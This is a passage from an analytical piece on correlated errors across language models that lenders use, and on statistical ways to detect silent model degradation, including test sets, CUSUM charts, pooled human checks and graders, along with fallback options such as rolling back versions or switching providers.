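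Under some plausible assumptions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the public ranking whatever the other does, even though the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own rankings. If both firms use the public ranking and it wrongly puts a weak candidate second, the firm that moves second hires that candidate. If that firm had made its own assessment, it might have chosen someone better.

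Lenders may be in the same position, since each has good reason to rent the most accurate model available and none gains by giving it up alone. The harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model arises even when the shared ranking works normally, so any harm from a fault would be additional. But Hedden and Raghavan stress that the harm in the model is modest and appears only under particular conditions.

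In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a pre-trained model, tend to fail the same people. If this is right, two lenders using loan products with different names and prompts would still share many errors if both products run on the same language model.

### How often different models make the same mistake

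*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

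When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if both were more accurate overall. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while high accuracy added 5.

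A lender can't put the 60% figure into the formula, because when the only answers are "approve" and "decline", two models that are both wrong always agree. The lender needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same file, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

Kim and colleagues' other test is closer to lending. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves. The correlation between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies was about 0.65. This is probably somewhat too high. An error is the gap between a model's rating and the human one, so an odd human rating counts as an error for both models.

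In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. If every firm used the same model and job description, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

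### What a backup model can and can't do

A backup from another provider protects against a fault at the first provider, because a routing error at Anthropic doesn't affect OpenAI's servers. It protects much less against the mistakes that good models share.

Suppose the main model and the backup are each 95% accurate when healthy, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. On a normal day, the main model gets 100 of a lender's 2,000 decisions wrong, and the backup would repeat about 52 of those mistakes. If a fault at the main provider then adds 60 errors on random files, the backup would get only one or two of those 60 wrong. The backup would therefore catch nearly all the errors caused by the fault, but only about half of the ones that were there all along. It might not help at all with the redesigned payslips, since both models could easily mistake a bonus for regular pay.

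A different company name also doesn't prove that the model is different. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A lender should test both models on its own past files before relying on one to back up the other. If all twelve lenders choose the same backup, switching to it would leave them just as concentrated as before.

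Using the backup to grade the main model has a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. The lender would see an accuracy figure inflated by the errors the two models share.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models can also fail on the same files because those files are hard. Suppose 90% of applications are easy, and each of two lenders gets 98% of them right. The other 10% are hard, and each lender gets 38% of them right. Each lender's overall accuracy is then 92%. Even if the lenders' errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 3.9% of all files, about six times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent across all files. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, although neither model has influenced the other.

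Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that this matters a great deal for the leaderboard results. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both studies.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is:

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* reflects how easy the question is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability. Once Jo and colleagues allowed questions to differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement on both leaderboards disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

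Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent, because they estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method treats the questions they miss as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess correlation, but it appeared among those same models as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise choosing the baseline from a theory of what should count as ordinary agreement, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating if the results differ. On the HuggingFace data some overlap remained, since the models fell into groups that matched their makers and model families better than their strengths by subject.

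An applicant whom three lenders wrongly refuse is harmed equally whether the file was hard or the models shared a flaw, so the refusal calculation should use the raw overlap. The baseline matters when a lender wants to know whether a different model would help, because switching does little if the file is hard for every model. To find out, twelve lenders that all use one model need results from a different model, or from underwriters who haven't seen the model's answer, because they can't tell by comparing their own results with one another.

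### The case that monoculture is less harmful than it looks

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture doesn't shut more people out when the number of places is fixed, contrary to the most common objection to it. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. With varied rankings, a candidate can miss out even if every firm ranks them second, because each firm may hire a different favourite. They extend the argument to lending, since lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

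They concede that a single algorithm excludes more people if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this comparison assumes more jobs when firms use different algorithms. For a hidden fault, though, the fixed score is the more realistic assumption. A lender's software decides each application as it arrives, and nobody relaxes the criteria because a competitor has wrongly refused someone. Over a year, a lender with money left over might look for overlooked borrowers, which would make that assumption less realistic. Even if total lending stayed the same, some of the money would go to the wrong people.

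Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that each made an independent assessment hired better people than firms that shared a single one, but firms that shared the average of all the independent assessments did best. A provider could in principle offer lenders such a combined model. That would reduce ordinary errors, but a fault in the router or the final step could still degrade every lender's decisions in the same week.

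They also note that monoculture may make bias easier to find and remove, because every outcome depends on one algorithm. In the scenario, the provider could fix all twelve lenders' future decisions with a single correction, whereas twelve separate faults would need twelve investigations.

### What supervisors say about common models

Financial supervisors have mainly worried about many firms going wrong at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risks, and so misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. The resulting losses could make banks lend less. The report compares this shared misjudgment with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. It also says that some households or businesses could lose access to services, which is the closest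 of these harms to the one caused by same-case overlap.

The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that firms may converge on the same models and data because they copy each other, models can improve as more people use them, and only a few models may be good enough. Because providers often don't disclose their training data, firms may also share sources without knowing it. A shock could then affect a group of firms with common models and data "as if it were a single institution". Customising a model may not change this much, since the pre-trained core usually stays the same. The Board expects little effect on market correlations if firms use language models mainly for tasks such as drafting documents, and says AI could reduce correlations if it helps investment firms build truly customised strategies.

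Changing supplier may not be enough to avoid correlated errors either. The AI Consortium's October 2025 warning about such errors also covers similar models from different vendors, according to the Bank of England's minutes. This fits Kim and colleagues' results.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) call the problem "model uniformity" in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board. They point out that traditional stress tests don't capture it well. Those tests use interbank exposure matrices, tables of how much each bank owes the others, to trace how one bank's failure would spread. If the twelve lenders owed each other nothing, the table would show no connection between them. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the problem is older than AI, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and banks already depend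 on a small set of credit-scoring models.

None of these documents estimates how often firms' models are wrong about the same customers. They give good reasons to test for overlap, but they don't help an author choose a value for *ρ*.

### Whether human review makes errors more independent

If staff judge files differently from the model and from each other, they can approve some of the people whom every model refuses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers indirect evidence from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

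The gap is probably smaller than it looks. An error here is the forecast minus what happened, so a surprising event gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. The human range also isn't directly comparable, because it comes from earlier research rather than from these 568 questions.

Spiro then tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models (*p* = 0.36). This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

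Loan officers judge a file less independently if they see the model's verdict before reading it. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and others in which people followed advice they knew came from AI even when it conflicted with other information they had. A lender that wants independent reviews should hide the verdict until the officer has made a decision. Even then, some of the officer's errors will coincide with the model's. Spiro found that people's biases before ChatGPT already resembled the models' biases across subjects, though the comparison covers only five categories.

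The amount of review also matters. In the invented example, staff re-check 1.5% of decisions, so even perfect reviewers would correct only 2 or 3 of a lender's 160 daily errors. If staff at three lenders instead reviewed every refusal, and each lender's staff independently reversed half of the wrongful ones, the share of sound applicants refused by all three would fall from 8% to 1%, assuming the model's errors fully coincide across lenders.

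### Measuring the overlap before the exercise

The organiser can estimate *ρ* directly. Prepare 1,000 test applications on which experienced underwriters agree, have every lender run them through its normal system, and collect the verdicts. For two lenders with the same error rate *p*:

*ρ* = (share of files that both get wrong − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If each lender gets 80 files wrong and 40 of those are the same, *ρ* is (0.04 − 0.0064) / 0.0736, or about 0.46. With so few shared errors, the true value could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.6. The test probably understates the real overlap, because the files underwriters agree on tend to be easier.

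The same files can show how much each difference between the lenders helps.

| Difference | Effect on getting worse in the same week | Effect on being wrong about the same applicant | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Little, if the fault is in the weights or serving stack | Probably small, and mostly on borderline files | Run each lender's prompt on one model |
| Applicant data | Little for a model-side fault; more if a shared data source changes | Potentially large | Remove one lender's additional data and count the changed verdicts |
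| Model version | Pinning protects against new weights | Small for closely related versions | Ask which model name each lender requests, then run both versions |
| Platform | Large for some serving faults | None while the model is healthy | Ask where each lender buys access, and apply the shares from past incidents |
| Human review | None on the model, but fewer errors reach applicants | Large if staff decide independently | Plant known errors and count how many staff correct |

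The prompt entry is cautious because earlier work by Wu and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that changing the prompt or sampling settings did not restore variety in a single model's output. That work covered tasks such as writing code, so the finding may not hold for loan decisions. For versions, the best evidence comes from two related Llama models, one of which could also process images. They gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. For platforms, the misrouting of August 2025 is a useful guide because it barely affected customers who bought Sonnet 4 through another cloud.

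If the lenders won't run a test, the scenario's author has to guess how far their errors coincide. For a healthy model's errors, 0.5 to 0.9 is reasonable for lenders that share the model and 0.3 to 0.6 for lenders with different models. The second range ends slightly below Kim and colleagues' 0.65 because their measure probably overstates the overlap. The additional errors from new weights should coincide about as much as the healthy model's errors, while those from a random sampler fault should hardly coincide.

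If *ρ* stayed at 0.7 and new weights raised the error rate from 5% to 8%, the share of sound applicants whom three lenders all refuse would rise from 3.5% to 5.6%, or 21 more people in every thousand.

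## Working out how long the loss stays hidden

The harm from a fault depends on how long it lasts and how much the lenders' errors overlap. Each of the twelve lenders makes 60 extra wrong decisions a day, so each week the fault goes unnoticed adds 420 wrong decisions at each lender and 5,040 across the group.

Real incidents give only a rough idea of how many weeks that might be. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 public failures of AI systems and classed 19 as silent, meaning that no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Excluding them leaves 14 silent failures out of 31. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure faults and 120 hours for model drift, but the drift figure is based on only a handful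 of incidents. A lender will get a better estimate by calculating the delay from the signals it has.

### Complaints and the shape of the answers

Complaints can start on the first day, but they are a weak signal in lending. People who get a loan they shouldn't have had don't complain, and people who are refused can't tell whether the model made a mistake. Suppose the lender turns down 800 people a day, and that 5% of those it wrongly refuses complain, as do 1% of the others it refuses. If wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 80 a day, complaints rise from 10 to 11.2. The daily count normally varies by about three, so the lender would need nearly four months of complaints to be reasonably sure of the rise.

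The next option is to track properties of the answers that software can count at no cost, such as their length, how often the model declines to answer, and the share of applications it approves. Length doesn't help a lender whose model gives one-word answers. These counts work well if the fault pushes all the errors in one direction. If all 60 additional errors are bad approvals, a lender that normally approves 60% of applicants will have clear evidence in about two days. The sampler fault described earlier moves the approval rate by only 0.7 points, so the lender would need about 42 days to detect the change, even when counting every decision.

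### A fixed test set

A lender can also save some past applications, have underwriters agree on the right answers, and send the whole set to the model every day. Comparing today's accuracy with last month's as if they came from two separate samples wastes information, because the applications are the same both times.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking only at the files whose score has changed. If the model is no worse, a changed file is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so about half the changes should be newly wrong answers. With 1,000 test files, new weights of the kind described earlier might produce 58 newly wrong answers and 29 newly right ones. If the model were no worse, 58 or more of those 87 changes would be newly wrong answers only about 0.1% of the time.

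Some scores also flip when the model hasn't changed. When the Amazon researchers ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of its scores changed, and up to 2.8% changed when they moved it to different hardware or software. The flips went both ways and nearly cancelled out. A lender that raised an alarm whenever answers changed would therefore get many false alarms.

The lender needs roughly 1,260 files to have an 80% chance of catching a three-point loss on its first day, with about one false alarm a year. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose answers never change. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions kept the same answer across ten deliberately noisy runs. A lender using this method would keep the borderline files and drop the easy ones. That makes sense for detecting new weights, but a sampler that randomly drops the top token changes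 the results on easy files as often as on hard ones. A lender worried about that fault should keep the easy files too.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, call continuous testing of this kind the only reliable defence against silent degradation. I think a lender should be more cautious. Tests on saved files can't detect an input shift, because last year's applications don't contain this year's payslips. The test requests may also miss the fault. A routing error that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about ten of the 1,260 files, and a fault that depends on how many requests a chip handles together might not appear if the lender runs its tests at 3 a.m., when traffic is likely to be low.

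### The checked sample

The checked sample covers live decisions, so it can pick up both model-side faults and input shift, but it is small. With 30 checks a day, staff would find an average of 1.5 errors when the model is healthy and 2.4 when it is degraded. They would find three or more on about 19% of healthy days and 43% of degraded ones, so one day's results are weak evidence either way.

The number of checks needed follows from how much the measured accuracy varies by chance. If staff check *n* decisions before the change and *n* after it, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is:

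√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / *n*] = √(0.1211 / *n*)

For a two-sided test at 5% significance, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The true difference is 0.03, so:

*n* = 2.8² × 0.1211 / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

A single lender making 30 checks a day needs about 35 days of checks after the change to detect the loss, plus the same number of checks from before the change. By then it has made 2,100 extra wrong decisions. Even then, it has a one-in-five chance of finding no significant difference.

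The calculation slightly overstates how long a lender with long records needs to detect the loss. If years of checks have established that the healthy accuracy is 95%, only the new sample is uncertain, and about 480 checks, or 16 days, are enough. In another respect it understates the time, because it assumes that someone knows when the fault began and runs the test only once. A lender that tests every day until it gets a statistically significant result will eventually get one even if the model is healthy.

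### Pooling the checks of twelve lenders

Together the twelve lenders check 360 decisions a day, so they reach 1,055 in about three days. They don't have to share any customer files, only how many decisions each lender checked and how many were wrong. But the three-day figure depends on several conditions.

- **The fault has to reach all of them.** If six lenders buy the model through an unaffected cloud, the pooled accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, and detecting that takes about 3,770 checks, or more than ten days. Analysing the two clouds separately brings it down to about six days for the affected group, so lenders should report their access route with their counts.
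- **The mix of lenders has to stay the same.** Suppose eleven lenders are at 95.5% and one, with harder applicants, is at 89.5%. If that one triples its checks, the pooled accuracy drops by 0.8 points although no model has got worse. Comparing each lender with its own past and then combining the differences avoids this.
- **Staff have to choose files at random and apply a stable standard.** A lender that starts checking only suspicious files will find more errors, as will one that tightens its definition of an error.
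- **The lenders' ordinary ups and downs have to be mostly independent.** If healthy accuracy drifts by about a point from day to day at all twelve lenders together, perhaps because different people apply at weekends, the pooled test takes nearly five days. The same drift adds only about two days to a single lender's 35.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Pooling averages out the luck of which files each lender checked, but not anything that affects all lenders on the same day.

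### Faults that touch only some requests

If a fault affects only 16% of requests, as the misrouting of August 2025 did at its worst, a three-point fall overall means a fall of about 19 points on those requests. The larger fall is much easier to detect if the lender measures those requests separately.

If the lender could pick out the affected requests, about 50 checks before the loss and 50 after would be enough to detect it. Roughly five of the lender's 30 daily checks would fall in that group, so detection would take about 11 days instead of 35. But if the fault is spread evenly across all requests, results for that group would fall by only 3 points, and the lender would need 220 days to detect the loss there.

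The lender also has to guess which groups to check, because customers can't see the provider's routing. It would have to divide its decisions by things like document type, file length or time of day. Checking ten groups gives ten chances of a false alarm, and correcting for that with a stricter threshold raises the 11 days to about 18. If the misrouted requests are scattered across all ten groups, dividing the sample doesn't help.

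Kübler and colleagues found the same trade-off with benchmarks. In their simulations, pooling all the tasks worked best when the loss was widespread, while testing the largest single drop worked best when the loss affected one task. For one compressed version of a Llama model, the pooled test gave a *p*-value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.01. They suggest running both, plus a third test that falls between them, and accepting a few more false alarms.

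### Keeping a running total

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for a lender that checks files every day and doesn't know when a fault might begin. It keeps a running total, *S*, and updates it after each checked decision:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. The constant *k* lies between the healthy and degraded error rates. For detecting a move from 5% to 8%, the best value is:

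*k* = ln(0.95/0.92) / ln[(0.08 × 0.95)/(0.05 × 0.92)] ≈ 0.064

Each wrong decision therefore adds 0.936 to the total, and each right one subtracts 0.064. Over 100 checks, 5 errors would lower the total by 1.4 and 8 errors would raise it by 1.6. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't push it low enough to hide a later fault. The lender raises an alarm when the total, *S*, reaches a threshold, *h*.

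A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. Standard approximations give both figures, using *H* = 0.502 × (*h* + 0.31), where the 0.31 allows for the last step overshooting the threshold:

- average checks between false alarms ≈ (*e*ᴴ − *H* − 1) / 0.0070
- average checks to detect the fall ≈ (*e*⁻ᴴ + *H* − 1) / 0.0081

| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms, one lender | Average time to detect the fall, one lender |
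|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 days | 5 days |
| 6 | 94 days | 9 days |
| 8.5 | About a year | 14 days |
| 12 | About 6 years | 21 days |

As the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially while the detection delay grows roughly linearly, so removing the last few false alarms adds fairly little delay. If the twelve lenders feed all their checks into one chart and accept one false alarm a year, they detect the fall in about two days on average.

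Most of the improvement from 35 days to 14 comes from treating the 95% baseline as known, since a single test with a known baseline takes 16 days. The chart therefore depends on that baseline being accurate. If the healthy error rate is 5.5% rather than 5%, the lender that expected one false alarm a year gets one about every 140 days. An error of that size is easy to make, because an estimate from 1,000 past checks can easily be off by about 0.7 points in either direction, and is often off by more.

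Standard CUSUM thresholds can also be unreliable on real data. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested CUSUM on models for radio networks, and the standard threshold missed its false-alarm target in 22 of 135 configurations. In the worst case, false alarms came five times as often as planned. A more careful calibration reduced them but typically made detection about 22% slower. *KAISEN* (2026), which tried three thresholds on clinical risk models, warns against choosing a threshold just because it gives no false alarms, since a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the chart reaches the threshold.

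### How many errors reviewers catch

All these figures assume that staff recognise every wrong decision they re-check. If they catch only some of the errors, the measured fall is smaller and takes longer to detect.

| Share of errors that staff catch | Accuracy they would report, before and after | Time for one lender |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0%, then 92.0% | 35 days |
| 77% | 96.2%, then 93.8% | 46 days |
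| 50% | 97.5%, then 96.0% | 73 days |
| 31% | 98.5%, then 97.5% | 119 days |

The 77% and 31% come from an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference. An underwriter with twenty minutes and the whole file should do better than these online workers, who spent about 50 seconds on each table, but a bad loan decision is usually more like the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot than like a typing mistake.

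Professionals also miss many faults in AI output. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), HR and banking professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice, and they followed it just as often whether or not the AI was designed to be fair.

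Experience helps people catch a model's errors, but perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study of 27 radiologists who believed they were using a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

*For the record* reports better results for medical notes made by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be that a doctor can compare a note with a conversation they remember, whereas a loan officer can compare a verdict only with their own reading of the file. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that when AI leaves something out of a legal draft, nothing in the text reveals the gap, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it. For lenders, this means underwriting the file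 from scratch with the verdict hidden, which is slower but is probably the only version of the checked sample that justifies the 35-day figure.

### A grader built on the same model

Staff only have time to check a sample of the 2,000 decisions, so a lender might have a language model check them all. If the checks run on the same hosted model as the decisions, one fault can degrade both.

Suppose the healthy grader flags 80% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones. On a normal day it flags 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and 38 of the 1,900 right ones, or 118 in total. Then new weights cause the model to mistake annual turnover for monthly income, which adds 60 wrong decisions. The grader makes the same mistake and approves all 60. It still flags 80 of the original 100 wrong decisions, plus 37 right ones, or 117 in total. The dashboard shows almost no change, although the error rate has risen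 from 5% to 8%.

Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, which means that the system is failing, the measurement gives a value it could equally have given if the system were working, and no other signal in use reveals the difference. Bajaj doesn't test same-model graders, but the example meets the definition if the lender has no other checks. It would be the "incidental" kind, in which a suitable measurement exists but nobody has set it up, rather than the "structural" kind, in which none of the available signals would be enough.

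The result depends on the fault. If a sampler loses its best token at random in one request out of 30, the grader's verdicts also flip, but on different files. The grader would then flag about 220 decisions a day instead of 118. About 125 would be real errors, up from 80, and about 96 would be correct decisions flagged by mistake, up from 38. The increase would alert the lender within a day, though partly because the grader was making more mistakes of its own.

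The research on graders mostly supports this worry. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based grader may give high marks to errors that GPT models consistently miss. But *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that models reviewing their own work caught more errors than any other reviewer tested. They also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and only a reviewer from a different model family significantly improved accuracy. So same-model graders aren't always lenient, but their flags can be hard to use.

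Adding graders helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The graders may also all be weak on the same kind of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with a single flaw. The judges were fairly good at scoring the flawed note lower if it contained a false statement, but close to guessing if it left something out. Having the AI list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the AI still caught only 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions. If a lender's model starts to overlook existing debts, the grader will probably have similar trouble noticing the omissions.

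The lender could correct for the grader's known error rates, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops in a more sophisticated form. The simplest version subtracts the 2% false-flag rate from the share of decisions flagged, then divides by 0.78, the difference between the grader's 80% catch rate and its false-flag rate. On the healthy day this gives the correct figure of 5%. On the day with the faulty weights it gives 4.9%, because the lender is still using the 80% catch rate when the true rate has dropped to 50%. Someone therefore has to keep re-measuring the grader against human decisions, which requires the human review that the grader was supposed to avoid.

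### Defaults

Final outcomes, such as loan defaults, are the last evidence to arrive, but they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a file. Suppose the lender approves 1,200 loans a day, and 40% of the bad ones default within a year, compared with 2% of the good ones. If bad approvals rise from 50 to 80 a day, defaults rise from 43 to about 54 per day of lending. Six days of loans would be enough to detect this increase, but the lender has to wait a year for the defaults, and longer if a payment holiday delays them, as happened after 2020.

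Defaults also reveal only mistaken approvals, not mistaken refusals. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it approves a few of them at random.

### Whether better monitoring removes the scenario

A competent lender would notice many model-side faults in much less than 35 days. The table assumes that re-checking a file takes 20 minutes and that reviewers catch every error.

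| Arrangement | Time to notice | Additional wrong decisions per lender by then | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checks a day, one test | 35 days | 2,100 | 10 staff hours a day |
| CUSUM on the same checks | 14 days on average | 840 | About one false alarm a year, and a baseline that has to be right |
| 300 checks a day, one test | 3.5 days | 210 | 90 more staff hours a day |
| Twelve lenders pool their checks | 3 days | 180 | A shared definition of an error, and reporting counts to one another |
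| CUSUM on the pooled checks | 2 days on average | 120 | Both of the above |
| 1,260 saved files, tested daily | 1 day | 60 | 63% more model requests, and 420 staff hours once to label the files |
| Grader from another provider on every decision | 1 day | 60 | 2,000 more requests a day, and regular checks of the grader |

The fixed test set is the best value in the table, and a lender that doesn't have one should probably build it before doing anything else. But the two arrangements that take one day would both miss the problem with the redesigned payslips. The saved files don't include any of these payslips, and a grader from another provider could easily make the same mistake about a bonus. Only under the arrangements that rely on staff might someone notice the problem, provided the staff know what the new payslips mean.

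Many organisations also lack the better arrangements. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The invented lenders start in roughly that position.

Better monitoring also changes which faults do the most damage. Halving the loss roughly quadruples the number of checks needed to detect it but only halves the daily harm. With pooled checks, a three-point loss lasts 3 days and causes 180 extra wrong decisions at each lender, while a one-point loss lasts about 23 days and causes about 450. If participants in an exercise already pool their checks, its author should therefore consider a smaller loss.

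## Deciding what to do when the evidence is still weak

Suppose one of the twelve lenders keeps a running total of the errors its staff find, and the total reaches the alarm threshold. The alarm is probably false, because the lender chose a threshold that gives about one false alarm a year, while a harmful change occurs at its endpoint only once every 5 to 25 years. At those rates, 4% to 17% of alarms come from a harmful change. Input shift would raise the share of real alarms, but nobody knows by how much.

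The lender can keep using the model while it checks further, return to an earlier version, switch to another model, move decisions to staff, or stop making decisions.

### More checking, with a deadline

If the model has lost three points, each extra day of checking results in 60 more wrong decisions. At a 10% chance of a fault, the expected number is six a day, so a day or two of checking adds little expected harm.

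The best use of that time is to run the 1,260 saved files described earlier through the model, if the lender has them but doesn't already run them daily. A healthy model would fail this test about once in 365 runs, and a model that had lost three points would fail it about four times in five. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of a real fault by about 290 and raises its probability to between 92% and 98%, while a pass lowers it to between 1% and 4%. Neither result is much evidence for or against input shift.

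Asking the other lenders takes little effort, but their answers are easy to misread. If each has one false alarm a year, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other eleven has one in the same week. One more alarm is therefore weak evidence, but four or five would be hard to explain by chance.

The lender can also hold back its letters and payments for a day while the test runs, so that if the model fails, that day's errors haven't reached anyone. If the model passes, 2,000 applicants have waited an extra day.

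Checking does harm when it has no deadline, because a manager who dislikes every other option can always ask for more data. The lender should decide beforehand how long it will wait. Waiting two days adds at most 120 wrong decisions if the fault is the expected size.

### When a fallback is worth using

A fallback is usually a little less accurate than the healthy model, or much more expensive. Suppose it is *g* points less accurate, and the suspected fault, if real, has lowered the model's accuracy by *d* points. Switching to the fallback reduces the expected number of errors only if the probability of a fault is above *g*/*d*.

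If the fallback is right 94% of the time, *g* is 1 and *d* is 3, so the lender should switch to the fallback when the probability of a fault passes one-third. The alarm alone doesn't justify switching, but the alarm and a failed test together do. The rule assumes that the fault doesn't affect the fallback, and whether that's true depends on the cause of the fault.

| Cause | Earlier version, same provider | Same model, another cloud | Another provider's model | Staff |
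|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Helps | Helps if that cloud still serves the old weights | Helps | Help |
| Serving stack | Helps only if the fault spares that version | Often helps | Helps | Help |
| Product layer | Rarely helps | Helps if the lender also leaves the product behind | Helps | Help |
| Input shift | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps only if that model handles the new cases better | Help if they understand what has changed |

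### Returning to an earlier version

When an alias has moved to new weights, the right response is to return to an earlier version. A lender can do this in minutes by changing the model name in its requests, and it already knows how well that version performed. A lender that pinned its version never received the new weights, so it has no change to reverse.

Faults in the serving stack also affect pinned versions, so going back to an older model may not avoid them. The fault that put stray characters into Claude's answers in August 2025 affected both Opus 4.1 and the older Opus 4, so switching back would not have avoided it. The misrouting that month affected only Sonnet 4, so a customer could have avoided it by changing models.

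The older version also has to be available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model fail. It has deprecated most models about a year after release. Anthropic gave notice for Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, so a lender that has moved to Sonnet 4.6 can no longer go back one version through Anthropic. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, so the old model may stay available longer there.

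OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. In October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so a lender would be unwise to count on six months. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date.

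Both companies send retirement emails to customers who are actively using the model. A lender that keeps an old version only as a fallback may not get one, and could discover that the model is gone on the day it needs it. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Sending the fallback a few saved files every week would show whether it is still available and whether the lender's current prompt still works on it.

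### Switching to another model

Switching to a backup model from another provider avoids the first provider's faults, but not the mistakes that good models share. The switch takes minutes if the lender has already connected and tested the backup. Otherwise, the contract, security review and testing could easily take longer than the fault lasts.

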